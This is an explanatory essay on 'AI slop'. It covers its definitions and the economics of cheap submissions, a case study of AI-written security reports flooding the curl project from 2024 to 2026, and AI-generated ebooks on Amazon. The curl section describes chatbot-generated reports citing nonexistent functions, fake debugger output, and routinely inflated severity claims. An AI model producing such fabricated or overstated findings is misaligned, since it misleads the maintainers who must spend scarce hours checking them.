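# Why low-effort AI-generated content spreads, and whether better models reduce it

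## What counts as slop, and the costs of making and checking it

Slop, or AI slop, is an informal term for text, images, video and computer code that people make with generative AI, with very little effort, and pass on to others, who must then work out whether it is any good. Generative AI systems turn a short written instruction, called a prompt, into finished-looking material within seconds. The best known are large language models, which write text and code. Slop appears in social media feeds, online bookshops, job applications, scientific journals and the inboxes of volunteer programmers. Many early complaints were about plain errors, such as merged bodies, misspelt signs and invented book titles. Better models can fix such errors, but they also make material easier to generate and more convincing, so they could increase the amount people have to sort through as easily as reduce it.

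### The word and its four meanings

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). Users of anonymous internet forums then applied it to films and other entertainment they found lazy and interchangeable. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, searched the archives of one such forum, 4chan, and found the earliest example of this use in February 2010. The AI sense goes back to at least 2022, according to Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, and it spread in May 2024, when a writer known as deepfates remarked on X that "slop" was becoming the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email.

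The programmer Simon Willison took up the remark the next day in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024). He objected to people sharing generated material they have not reviewed with others who did not ask for it, not to the tools, which he uses himself. Merriam-Webster instead defines slop by its low quality and, usually, large quantity. The software executive Phil Libin told Axios (2025), in *"AI slop" is in the eye of the beholder*, that output is slop when people use AI to make mediocre things with less effort, and a gain when they use it to make something better than they could have made without it. Willison (2026) quotes a Bluesky user who described slop as "something that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce".

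That last version comes closest to explaining why slop spreads, but it should specify that the maker and the receiver are different people. Otherwise it also covers someone who asks a model for a long answer and spends more effort reading it than they spent writing the prompt. Slop is better defined as generated content that took its maker little effort and leaves the receiver to check or make sense of it. It may be false, empty or merely unwanted.

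People use the word "slop" for at least four different things, one of which is false content. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with books that do not exist. The newspaper's owner had bought the supplement from a syndicator and had not reviewed it. A librarian could find the fake titles in such a list in minutes, and a model that invented fewer titles would have prevented the embarrassment.

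Other slop contains few false statements because it says very little. A science teacher in the American South described on Reddit a colleague's AI-generated slides, which rephrased the same few sentences beside stock photographs and left out material that the tests cover. Almost everyone on the team agreed to use them after a quick scan. A document like that has no single error to catch, so a reader may have to go through all of it to find out that it was not worth reading.

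People also call something "slop" when they recognise a machine's style. Colin Fraser, another writer in Willison's collection, describes slop as "collapsing to the mode", the mode being the most common value in a distribution, and gives the example of ten million nearly identical cartoon selfies. Some Reddit users in Li and Banks's study approved of a picture's message but rejected the picture solely because of its origin. Style is a clue to how something was made, but not a reliable guide to whether it is correct. Readers rely on it because recognising a style takes much less effort than checking the content.

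Some of the content people complain about is sound, and would have been welcome in smaller numbers. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem among the security reports his project receives, but that reports were arriving at about double the rate of 2025. A report whose sender has done the work is not slop under the definition above, but it still takes someone an afternoon to check.

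How often each complaint comes up depends on who is complaining. Li and Banks coded 516 posts and comments about AI slop from six Reddit forums. Visible defects such as fused limbs came up in 108 of them, saturated feeds in 43, factual distortion in 39 and non-human origin in 35. Falsehood would probably come up more often among librarians or programmers, because these forums were about images and video. In 68 of the posts and comments, people said they enjoyed slop. That is hard to reconcile with a definition based on quality alone, but less so with one that considers the receiver, because a viewer who laughs at a talking cat has nothing to check. Li and Banks treat slop as a fuzzy set, and they cite an attempt to measure slop in text that also found judgements do not divide neatly into yes and no.

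### An accurate report that nobody has read

Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that any formal boundary will separate slop from other content. They describe it by family resemblance, proposing three features that typical examples share. Superficial competence is the display of a skill that would take a person training, such as clean grammar or photorealistic lighting, without the substance, craft or wish to communicate that one would expect behind it. Asymmetric effort means that an easy prompt has replaced nearly all the work the item would have needed without AI, even if the maker tried several prompts. Mass producibility means that the item comes from a system that can make and distribute any number of similar items, including versions for a single person.

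The shrimp-bodied Jesus that circulated on Facebook has all three features. A competent office document is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer asks a model why a payment system fails every night, gets back 300 correct lines, and forwards them to a colleague without reading them. The effort is clearly asymmetric. The report is also mass producible, at least in the sense that the engineer could order another for every fault on the list, though nobody designed this one for a mass audience. It fits only part of the definition of superficial competence. It has substance, because it correctly identifies the cause of the fault on, say, line 212. But nobody decided what the colleague needed to know, so it doesn't reflect a wish to communicate.

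The colleague does not know that the report is accurate, and the engineer cannot vouch for it, so the colleague has to check it as carefully as if it were false. This makes the report slop by the definition above, even if a more accurate model had written it. The engineer could have prevented this by spending twenty minutes reading the report. If the colleague had asked the model directly, the same 300 lines would have been an ordinary, rather long-winded answer.

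In July 2026 the software engineer Kenton Varda banned AI-written descriptions of code changes from his team, in a post that Willison (2026) republished. He called the descriptions "worse than useless" because they listed details that any reviewer could see in the code but left out the overall purpose, which the code didn't show. Armin Ronacher was receiving generated fault reports about a coding tool called Pi that were often wrong as well as long. He mostly wanted senders to cut them down to what they had observed themselves: the command they ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error.

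### When sending pays

Why would anyone send such things? Because sending can pay even when success is rare. A person who is only after the reward submits an item when

acceptance rate × reward > production cost.

Acceptance can mean a sale, a job interview, a published paper or a confirmed security flaw. Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, apply almost exactly this condition to scientists who submit papers to a journal. They build on a model from Bergstrom and Gross (2025), *Will anyone review this paper?*, in which the weakest author who still submits has a chance of acceptance equal to cost divided by reward. Authors with worse prospects don't submit, which filters papers before review without any effort by the journal.

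A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the cost of production. A software project pays 500 dollars for a genuine security flaw and confirms 2 per cent of the reports it gets, so each report earns its sender 10 dollars on average. If a report takes five hours to write and the sender values an hour at 20 dollars, it costs 100 dollars and is worth writing only if its chance of being confirmed is above 20 per cent. If a model cuts the work to five minutes, the cost falls to about 1.67 dollars and the break-even chance to one in 300, so a report with a 2 per cent chance is well worth sending.

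Stricter judging does not restore the old restraint either. Suppose the project becomes five times as strict and confirms only 0.4 per cent. The expected reward falls to 2 dollars, which still exceeds the cost of 1.67 dollars. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) makes the general point with a model of AI research and peer review, in which a large enough cut in cost makes work aimed at acceptance worthwhile even where careful reviewers favour exploratory work. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, only the ratio of cost to reward matters, so cutting the cost to a sixtieth, as in the example, has the same effect on submissions as multiplying the prize by sixty.

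The rule leaves out reputation, which many people risk losing. Willison says he doesn't publish slop because he stakes his credibility on what he signs. That potential loss can be added to the production cost, but it is close to zero for a throwaway account. The rule also leaves out gains that some senders get without acceptance. In Kuhle's model in *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), authors get a private benefit from each paper they write, even if nobody reads it, since hiring committees may count publications. People also misjudge their chances. Someone who cannot tell a real flaw from an imagined one may sincerely believe that a report with a 2 per cent chance of acceptance is nearly certain to be accepted, and will send it even when the true odds don't justify the production cost.

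The receiver's burden is the number of items multiplied by the time it takes to check each one. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) applies this formula to patent offices, courts and journals, and compares the result with the hours that reviewers have. Suppose each report to the invented project takes half an hour to check. One sender can produce 60 reports in the five hours that a single report used to take, and the project needs 30 hours to check them. If 2 per cent of reports are confirmed, the project spends 25 hours for every real flaw.

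The sender pays for none of that. If the project's time is also worth 20 dollars an hour, each report costs the project 10 dollars to check. A sender who had to cover this would spend 11.67 dollars in total for an expected return of 10 dollars, and would stop. This is the argument for submission fees, which *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) studies for scientific journals. A 10-dollar fee would deter a sender with a 2 per cent chance but have little effect on one with a 20 per cent chance, whose report is worth 100 dollars on average. It would also keep out honest people who cannot pay, which matters more when the senders are students or volunteers.

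Email spam is the precedent for slop. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the roughly $200 million that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide.

### What a better model changes

A better model changes both sides of the submission rule. It lowers the production cost because it needs fewer attempts and less correction, and it raises the acceptance rate because more of its output is right or at least convincing. Both changes make submitting more attractive. The rule does not determine how many items a person sends, but Kuhle offers a simple way to calculate this. He assumes that each further paper is harder to write than the one before, so authors stop at some point. The number they write equals the expected benefit of one paper divided by a cost parameter. Halving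 the cost parameter therefore doubles the number of papers, and doubling the expected benefit doubles it again.

This example uses invented figures and assumes the security project has a hundred senders. The better model halves the cost parameter and doubles the confirmation rate, while checking still takes half an hour.

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rate | 2% | 4% |
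| Reports sent per month | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Real flaws among them | 20 | 160 |
| Worthless reports | 980 | 3,840 |
| Hours needed to check everything | 500 | 2,000 |
| Hours per real flaw | 25 | 12.5 |

The average report is twice as likely to identify a real flaw, so the project finds each flaw in half the time, but it also receives nearly four times as many worthless reports. Whether the project is better off depends on whether it can ignore some reports. With 1,000 hours, it could check half of them and find 80 flaws, four times as many as before. A bookshop or a casual reader would be satisfied with a similar tradeoff, but a security team has reason to be less satisfied, because the unchecked reports contain another 80 real flaws.

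The table assumes that the project accepts whatever is genuine. Many receivers instead have a fixed number of places, such as a journal with limited pages or an employer with one vacancy. A better AI model cannot raise everybody's acceptance rate in these cases, and if all applicants use it, the gains in polish largely cancel out, but applying still takes less effort. In Liu and Tan's mathematical model, overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, which improves the odds of weak papers and so attracts more of them. When they cut the cost of submitting from 0.20 to 0.08 of the reward, with small changes in reviewing capacity and accuracy, the share of authors who submit rises from 53 per cent to practically all, and the average quality of accepted papers falls from 0.447 to 0.346 on a scale from zero to one. The change happens suddenly at a threshold. After that, even doubling the number of reviewers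 does not reverse it, but roughly halving the error in their judgements does. The figures depend on assumed parameters that nobody has fitted to a real journal, though the sudden jump appeared across the settings that Liu and Tan tried.

The strongest reason for optimism is that receivers can use the better models too. If checking took as little effort as writing, the burden in the table would shrink again. To stay at 500 hours with 4,000 reports, the project would have to cut each check from 30 minutes to seven and a half. In Kuhle's model, if the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing, readers check a wider range of authors, including unknown ones. Otherwise they rely on reputation, ignoring newcomers and trusting established names unread, until the checked share of papers approaches zero. In Achim's model, easier production never reduces verified knowledge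 when an editor can observe quality directly. Losses occur when quality is hidden, because weak researchers can now imitate the ambitious scope that used to set strong ones apart.

Naito is sceptical that greater accuracy will reduce reviewers' work much. He divides the work on each item into identifying what kind of statement it is, judging it, and responding to it. The response may be a reasoned rejection or a software patch, and it takes no less work when the item is right. A confirmed flaw makes more work than a bogus one, because somebody has to fix it. Judging may well get faster, but he thinks this is largely because reviewers who seldom see errors stop looking for them, and so miss the rare ones. His argument concerns fields where no mechanical check exists and a named person must answer for the result. It is much weaker where a program can test the item.

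So we cannot predict from the rule alone how better models affect slop. Three outcomes are possible, and we can distinguish them using figures on volume, acceptance and checking time.

Better models may reduce the number of worthless items, not just their share. The developer Soohoon Choi, whom Willison quotes, expects this for code, because good code is cheaper to generate and maintain and competition between models will reward it. His argument is persuasive when the person who generates the code also has to maintain it, but weaker when someone else does, which is the situation the submission rule describes.

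The same low effort may instead continue in a more polished form. In that case, items look better at first glance, but about the same share pass a careful check, and each check takes longer because the clues that allowed a quick judgment are gone. The blogger Thane Ruthenis had this experience with Deep Research, an AI tool that writes long reports. At first he found its summaries dense and intelligent, but he later decided that most were "just AI slop underneath anyway".

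Finally, more sound work may arrive than anyone can check. The acceptance rate then climbs, but checking everything still takes more hours than reviewers have. In April 2026, for example, Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that curl was receiving less slop, that many of the reports were really good, and that he was spending hours a day on them.

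## Vulnerability reports to the curl project, 2024 to 2026

Stenberg's curl project is a useful case for studying how slop changes as models improve. Its maintainers give every security report a verdict, and Stenberg published figures before AI-written reports became a nuisance, while they were at their worst, and after they got better. curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it, and Stenberg estimates that it has up to 30 billion installations, so one serious flaw could expose many people. In 2025 a team of seven assessed the reports, and only Stenberg worked on curl full time.

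The curl team may confirm that a report describes a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, and publish it under a number in the international CVE catalogue. It may instead find an ordinary bug, which is worth fixing but poses no security risk, or find nothing wrong.

### A bounty that worked for five years

In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, offering money for reports of vulnerabilities. People sent their reports through HackerOne, a commercial platform that keeps them private while the team works on them. Rewards were roughly 500 dollars for a low-severity flaw, 2,500 for medium severity and almost 5,000 for high severity. Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*, counted 477 reports over the first five and a half years, which he put at about six a month. The team had confirmed 73 (15.4 per cent) as vulnerabilities. Another 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described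 no fault.

Those 311 reports did little harm. Some senders had forwarded the results of an automatic scanner, and others complained that curl's website exposed information that was already public. The team could usually dismiss such reports within minutes. Stenberg worried more about long, good-looking reports, whether written by a person or an AI, because they took so long to debunk. Enough of them could force the team to drop everything else. He still called the bounty "an absolute and undisputed success".

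The senders also had a decent financial incentive. The project had paid out 84,260 dollars, or about 177 dollars per report, counting both good and bad reports.

### Invented flaws

In 2025, six years into the bounty, Stenberg had marked only 11 of 520 reports as AI slop, according to a post under his social media name, bagder (2025). A few months later, in July, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20 per cent of the year's submissions were AI slop and only about 5 per cent were genuine vulnerabilities. He also saw more "human slop", which was just as bad but showed no clear sign that an AI had written it. If the average payment was still about 1,220 dollars, a report with a 5 per cent chance of earning it was worth 61 dollars on average, which is plenty for a sender who only has to write a prompt.

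A May 2025 report described a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. The sender supplied a demonstration program, a description of the test machine and output from a debugger, which shows what a program was doing when it crashed. The function at the centre of the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Stenberg told the FOSDEM software conference he had been inexperienced at the time and had wasted far too much time on the report.

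Stenberg learned to recognise AI-generated reports. They were much too long and too polite, since people who find bugs are usually a bit annoyed. They were also in perfect English, with every word of the title capitalised. If the team asked a question, the sender pasted it into the chatbot and sent back an apology with a new explanation. Nearly every sender labelled the flaw critical, the level with the top reward of 10,000 dollars. But Stenberg thought many of them were sincere. In his view, they had asked ChatGPT to find a security problem, it had produced one, and they felt they ought to report it.

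Each report took three or four team members half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of combined work. Some part-time members had perhaps three hours a week for curl, so a single invented flaw could take up all of that time. Eight such reports arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote his July post.

### The measures that failed

According to Brockmeier, the project first asked senders to declare any use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after the first three or four submissions. In a 2025 post that OSNews quotes, Stenberg announced that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent slop, but banned users could open a new account the next day. He also published the worst reports to shame their senders, which helped somewhat but not enough.

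HackerOne lowers a sender's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but the sender can escape this penalty, like a ban, by opening a new account. One contributor suggested accepting reports only from people with a positive score. Stenberg replied on the curl (2025) mailing list that HackerOne offered no such setting. He also considered charging a fee that honest reporters would get back, but decided it was too hostile for an open project and too much trouble to run.

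In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the bounty program would stop on 31 January 2026. It had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over 100,000 dollars. He estimated that one report in 20 or 30 was real by then, compared with one in six in the past. In its official notice, reproduced in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

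Some people were already using AI well. According to *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025), curl received its first accurate report that seemed to be AI-assisted on 11 August 2025, from a Google team called Big Sleep. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than two hundred possible faults, most of them found with a code analyser called ZeroPath. The maintainers made about 50 fixes from it. Few of the rest were complete false alarms, though many were too minor to bother with. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle found another real vulnerability the same month. Rogers and Fort were specialists with purpose-built tools, while the typical slop sender had a chatbot. The same seven people were receiving both slop and excellent AI-assisted work while the bounty was still running.

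### The reports get better

At first it was unclear whether ending the bounty had helped. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that it might not make much difference, and he told LeadDev (2026) that the slop was still coming. Three weeks later he reported in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) that the flow had "dried out substantially". But the project had also moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub on the day the bounty ended, and he suspected that some senders hadn't found the new address. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a reward. Stenberg half expected the slop to return too.

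When reports returned, they arrived at about double the 2025 rate. The team confirmed 15 to 16 per cent of them as vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the slop began, and many more of the others described ordinary bugs. Almost all the senders had used AI. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, one of his weekly emails, gave the average gap between reports as 20 hours and described the good ones as "a better load to suffer under, but a load it is". In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that fabricated reports had been practically gone since the spring.

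Other projects went through the same change. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. The kernel's security list received two or three reports a week around 2024, then about ten a week over the following year, and the increase was all slop. From the start of 2026 it received five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the list had to bring in more maintainers. Willison also quotes Tarreau's colleague Greg Kroah-Hartman, who said that slop had never really worried the kernel team and that "the world switched" about a month before he spoke. When Stenberg asked on social media whether others saw the trend, people from more than twenty projects said yes, including Firefox, Python, Django and Wireshark. The poll was informal, and people who were receiving many reports were probably the most likely to answer.

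### The reward or the tools?

The end of bounty payments and better tools could each explain the improvement at curl. When asked what he had changed, Stenberg answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). That isn't quite right, because he had ended the bounty only a month before the improvement. People who sent in invented flaws in the hope of 10,000 dollars no longer had a reason to do so.

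But removing a reward can only reduce the number of reports. If that had been the whole cause, the confirmation rate would have risen because there were fewer bad reports, and the number of real flaws reported would have stayed level or fallen. Instead, that number rose from roughly one every ten weeks in the first half of 2025, when the team received about two reports a week and confirmed 5 per cent of them, to more than one a week in spring 2026. Only better tools, or more people using them, can explain that increase.

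It is harder to say why reports of invented flaws stopped. The Linux kernel is the most useful comparison, because its security team had no bounty. It still received slop, and accurate reports replaced the slop at about the same time as at curl. At FOSDEM, a member of another project that had never offered a bounty told Stenberg that its reports had risen by 600 per cent. So slop can arrive, and later give way to good reports, at a project that offers no cash reward. Kroah-Hartman said that nobody knew what had caused the switch.

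A project that kept paying for reports throughout would provide stronger evidence. Firefox is a candidate because its maker, Mozilla, has long paid for reports of security flaws, but a yes in Stenberg's poll gives no rates to compare. Such projects may also be becoming rarer. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that paid for curl's rewards, had suspended payments by April 2026, and Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* linked the decision to the same flood of reports.

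Ending the bounty did not remove every reward. Researchers still get public credit for each CVE, and for a company that sells an AI security tool, finding a flaw in one of the world's most scrutinised programs is good advertising. Most of the reports waiting in curl's queue in early September 2026 came from Aisle, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*. An invented report earns no such credit, and a company, unlike a throwaway account, has a reputation to protect. The most likely explanation is that better tools produced the good reports and would probably have displaced much of the slop on their own, while ending the bounty removed some of the people least likely to check their work.

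### Why a good report takes longer

The table gives a rough estimate, based on Stenberg's rates, of how the change affected the team's workload. Each report is assumed to take five hours of combined work, which is near the middle of the range he gave in July 2025.

| | Average, 2019 to 2024 | First half of 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 6 | 9 | 36 |
| Confirmation rate | 15% | 5% | 15–16% |
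| Confirmed vulnerabilities per month | 0.9 | 0.45 | 5.6 |
| Hours of assessment per month | 30 | 45 | 180 |
| Hours per confirmed vulnerability | 32 | 100 | 32 |

The hours spent per real flaw rose only temporarily, during the slop period. But the total workload quadrupled between early 2025 and April 2026, to 180 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job.

The number of reports that described neither a bug nor a vulnerability probably grew as well. Before November 2026, about 43 per cent of the year's reports described ordinary bugs, which leaves roughly 41 per cent that described neither. At April's rate, that is about 15 a month. In the bounty's first five and a half years the share was 65 per cent, but that was only about four a month. Senders of the newer reports have typically noticed something real but odd that curl's documentation already mentions or warns against, and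 they rarely invent a problem.

Five hours is too low for the good reports. A team member can reject a bad report as soon as one essential claim fails, for example because the function does not exist. In a sound report no essential claim fails, so the team has to check all of it. Somebody reads up on the protocol and the code, builds the right version of curl and tries to trigger the fault. The team then decides whether an attacker could use it and how much harm that could do, which often means a long discussion with a sender who thinks it is worse than the team does. If an attacker could use it, the team writes a fix, works out which release introduced the flaw, and drafts a public advisory. For some paying customers it also adapts the fix to older releases. The fix is usually quick, but *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for a technical meeting in October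 2026, puts the assessment at "hours to days per issue".

Better models do save some of this work. They often supply a good reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to make. A reproducer helps show that the reported behavior occurs, but the team still has to judge whether it matters.

The same slides quote an extreme example from Contrast Security, which sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the claim. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost 315 dollars and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost about 128,000 dollars in staff time, roughly 400 times the price of the scan, not including the cost of fixing any faults.

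### A month off, then work in public

The daily number of reports varied widely around the April average. Late that month, several days passed without one. On one Thursday in May, a public holiday, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as the project had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. The team had assessed most of them by the following Monday. In late May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that the project was averaging more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He already worked about 50 hours a week on curl and was now working more, nearly all of it on security reports. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

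The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and the maintainers returned to features and code they had neglected, or went on holiday. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He ignored the one report that reached his private address. He could not yet say whether attackers had gained anything from the pause. The backlog he feared for August did not appear at first, and few reports arrived that month, although other security teams he belongs to had seen no lull in July.

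A report of 15 September shows why the curl team won't permanently ignore most reports. Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic had used its new scanning service, OSS Scanner, to find a flaw that could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high-severity, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It had published only two vulnerabilities of that severity since 2021.

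The team cannot easily ignore minor flaws either. The CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to assign a number to a real vulnerability, somebody else will. In mid-October, about ten reports a day arrived for several days, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The team then changed its procedure, asking people from 26 October to post low- or medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub and to send only the serious ones in private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) conceded that this would not reduce the work per report and would give attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw, but he hoped that more people would share the work.

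Volunteers can now see curl's open problems, and a fair number have submitted a fix for one, often with AI help. By late November, more than 200 people had contributed code to curl in 2026, a record. But part of the burden has moved to code review, where Stenberg now spends more of his own time.

### Forty-five findings in one email

Because OSS Scanner had found the September flaw, curl enrolled in the service. On 5 November the project received an automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of low severity and one of medium, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Each finding had its own report and a reproducer, and many had a proposed fix. To avoid overloading the team, Stenberg posted the 45 vulnerability reports on GitHub over several days.

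The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The last had the facts backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91 per cent) pointed to something worth fixing, but only 11 per cent were vulnerabilities, as the email had called them. That figure is not directly comparable with the spring's 15 to 16 per cent, because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Other expert scans have also been better at finding faults than at judging them. In May someone with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, ran it on curl and sent the team a list of five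 "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported that the team agreed with one. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described.

Finding a bug requires knowledge of the code, but judging its severity also requires knowing how people use the program. Many recent reports describe a sequence of options that nobody would plausibly use, or a failure that would occur every time, so any programmer would notice it immediately. A model can show that such a sequence breaks something without recognizing that no one uses it. People also tend to overstate severity. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a flaw. Researchers are credited with a CVE for reporting a vulnerability but get little for reporting an ordinary bug, so models may be repeating a bias that this incentive had already created in people.

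Reports are hardly more concise than before. They now run to hundreds of lines and often explain the same thing several times. Stenberg thinks human writers are still easily better at avoiding this. He asks senders to begin with a few sentences in their own words explaining the problem and the harm it does. He says senders who can't do this don't understand the flaw well enough to report it. This request would also have caught many of the fabricated reports of 2025, with almost no extra work for honest senders.

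Duplicate reports are a newer problem that better tools have made worse, because people who run similar tools on the same code tend to find the same faults. Tarreau said that duplicates had never appeared on the kernel list before 2026 and now appeared daily. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called that list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people spent all their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had fixed the bug a month earlier (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Even a flawless report adds nothing if it is a duplicate. Private reporting makes duplicates more likely because the second finder cannot see the first report, so curl's move to public reports should help.

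The flow of reports has remained uneven since then. In the week before 21 November, curl received eight new reports and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. Two weeks later, OSS Scanner delivered another 25 findings, all of low severity. The team was preparing a release with 19 vulnerabilities to announce and put off looking at the new findings until it was out, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

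## Self-published books on Amazon

Amazon largely leaves customers to judge self-published ebooks, whereas the curl team has to judge every report itself. Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's service for authors, lists books at almost no cost and without an editor selecting them. Shoppers choose books by their covers, free samples, star ratings and sales rank. If shoppers can skip bad books quickly, a flood of new books may do readers little harm, and any good ones are a gain. Authors may still lose, because more books are competing for the same shoppers.

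*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) examines ebooks of every kind, mainly to determine whether readers have gained from AI. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the daily sales of self-published novels to measure how the AI-written ones affected the rest.

### Three times as many books

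Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language ebooks using Amazon's search pages, which show roughly how many titles came out in each category and month. The total rose from about 100,000 a month between 2020 and mid-2022 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. Growth varied widely by category. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and 5.3 times as many self-help books, but slightly fewer books on education and teaching.

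To find out how many of the new books contained AI text, they ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. It flagged almost none of the books from before 2023, but 23 per cent of those from 2023, 34 per cent from 2024 and 53 per cent from 2025. Detectors make mistakes, but these figures fit the growth in titles. If AI accounted for all of the increase since 2022, its share of new books in 2025 would be 58 per cent.

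A book counted as an AI book if the detector flagged any part of its preview. A flagged book isn't necessarily slop, because its author may have checked and rewritten the whole text, and a detector cannot measure that effort.

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for these books, so they used ratings instead. They took the number of ratings each book had by April 2026 and estimated how many it would have six years after release. Among books from the same category and month, AI books got 61 per cent fewer ratings than the others and scored about 0.2 stars lower. The AI books also had worse sales ranks, which suggests the gap in the number of ratings isn't just due to their readers being less inclined to leave them.

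Many of the new books have almost no readers. In eight small categories, Reimers and Waldfogel found 36 authors who debuted in 2024 or 2025 and already had at least 50 titles. One had 456 titles, with 37 reader ratings in total. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who had 445 books on sale, all written by ChatGPT. Some had never sold a copy, and he was trying to add ten a week.

### How a worse average can give readers a better choice

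The average new book has become less popular, but few people buy an average book. They look for one near the top of a list, and how appealing the top books are also depends on how many books are on the list. Reimers and Waldfogel describe this with a simple model of market entry, in which each new book's quality, meaning whatever makes people buy it, is drawn at random from a distribution.

Suppose the appeal of books follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of 1,000 new books, the 100th best is at the boundary of the top 10 per cent, so it scores 1.28. If AI increases the number of books to 5,000 and lowers the mean by 0.5, the 100th best is at the boundary of the top 2 per cent, 2.05 standard deviations above the new mean. It scores 2.05 − 0.5 = 1.55, which is higher than before even though the average book is worse. If the mean falls by 1 instead, the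 100th best scores only 1.05, and readers who get that far down the list are worse off than before. The 100th best book is equally appealing in both cases if the mean falls by 0.77, the difference between 2.05 and 1.28.

The same calculation for other places on the list gives these scores:

| Place on the list | 1,000 books, mean 0 | 5,000 books, mean −0.5 | 5,000 books, mean −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
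| Best | 3.09 | 3.04 | 2.54 |
| 10th | 2.33 | 2.38 | 1.88 |
| 100th | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.05 |
| 500th | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

With a fall of 0.5, the best book is no better than before, but the 500th-best is much better. Outstanding books are so rare on a bell curve that even five times as many attempts produce few of them. Reimers and Waldfogel found a similar pattern on Amazon. In categories that grew faster, the 200 most-read new books each month were no more popular than before, but lower-ranked books were, especially those below about 600th place.

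The last column of the table also assumes that AI books replace human ones, or that authors who used to write good books now generate poor ones. If people keep writing the same books as before and AI only adds to them, the 100th best book cannot get worse, however bad the additions are.

AI-generated books don't seem to have crowded out books written without AI. Authors who were already publishing before 2023 have released more books since then, and according to the latest version of Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), the number they publish without AI has stayed stable. In a market for stock images, by contrast, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI crowded out other work.

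### Why the estimated gain to readers shrank

Economists call the benefit to buyers consumer surplus, the difference between what people were willing to pay and what they paid. The paper's estimate of how much AI has added to this surplus is now much lower than in the first version.

| Version | What it compares | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | A world where all books came from the 2023–25 market with one where all came from the 2020–22 market | +21% at the actual number of releases, +53% if releases tripled |
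| NBER summary, May 2026 | The same | About +5% and +10% |
| May 2026 revision | Each year's new books with and without the AI books | +0.4% for 2023, +3.3% for 2024, +7.2% for 2025 |
| Latest abstract | AI books' contribution | "only modestly" positive |

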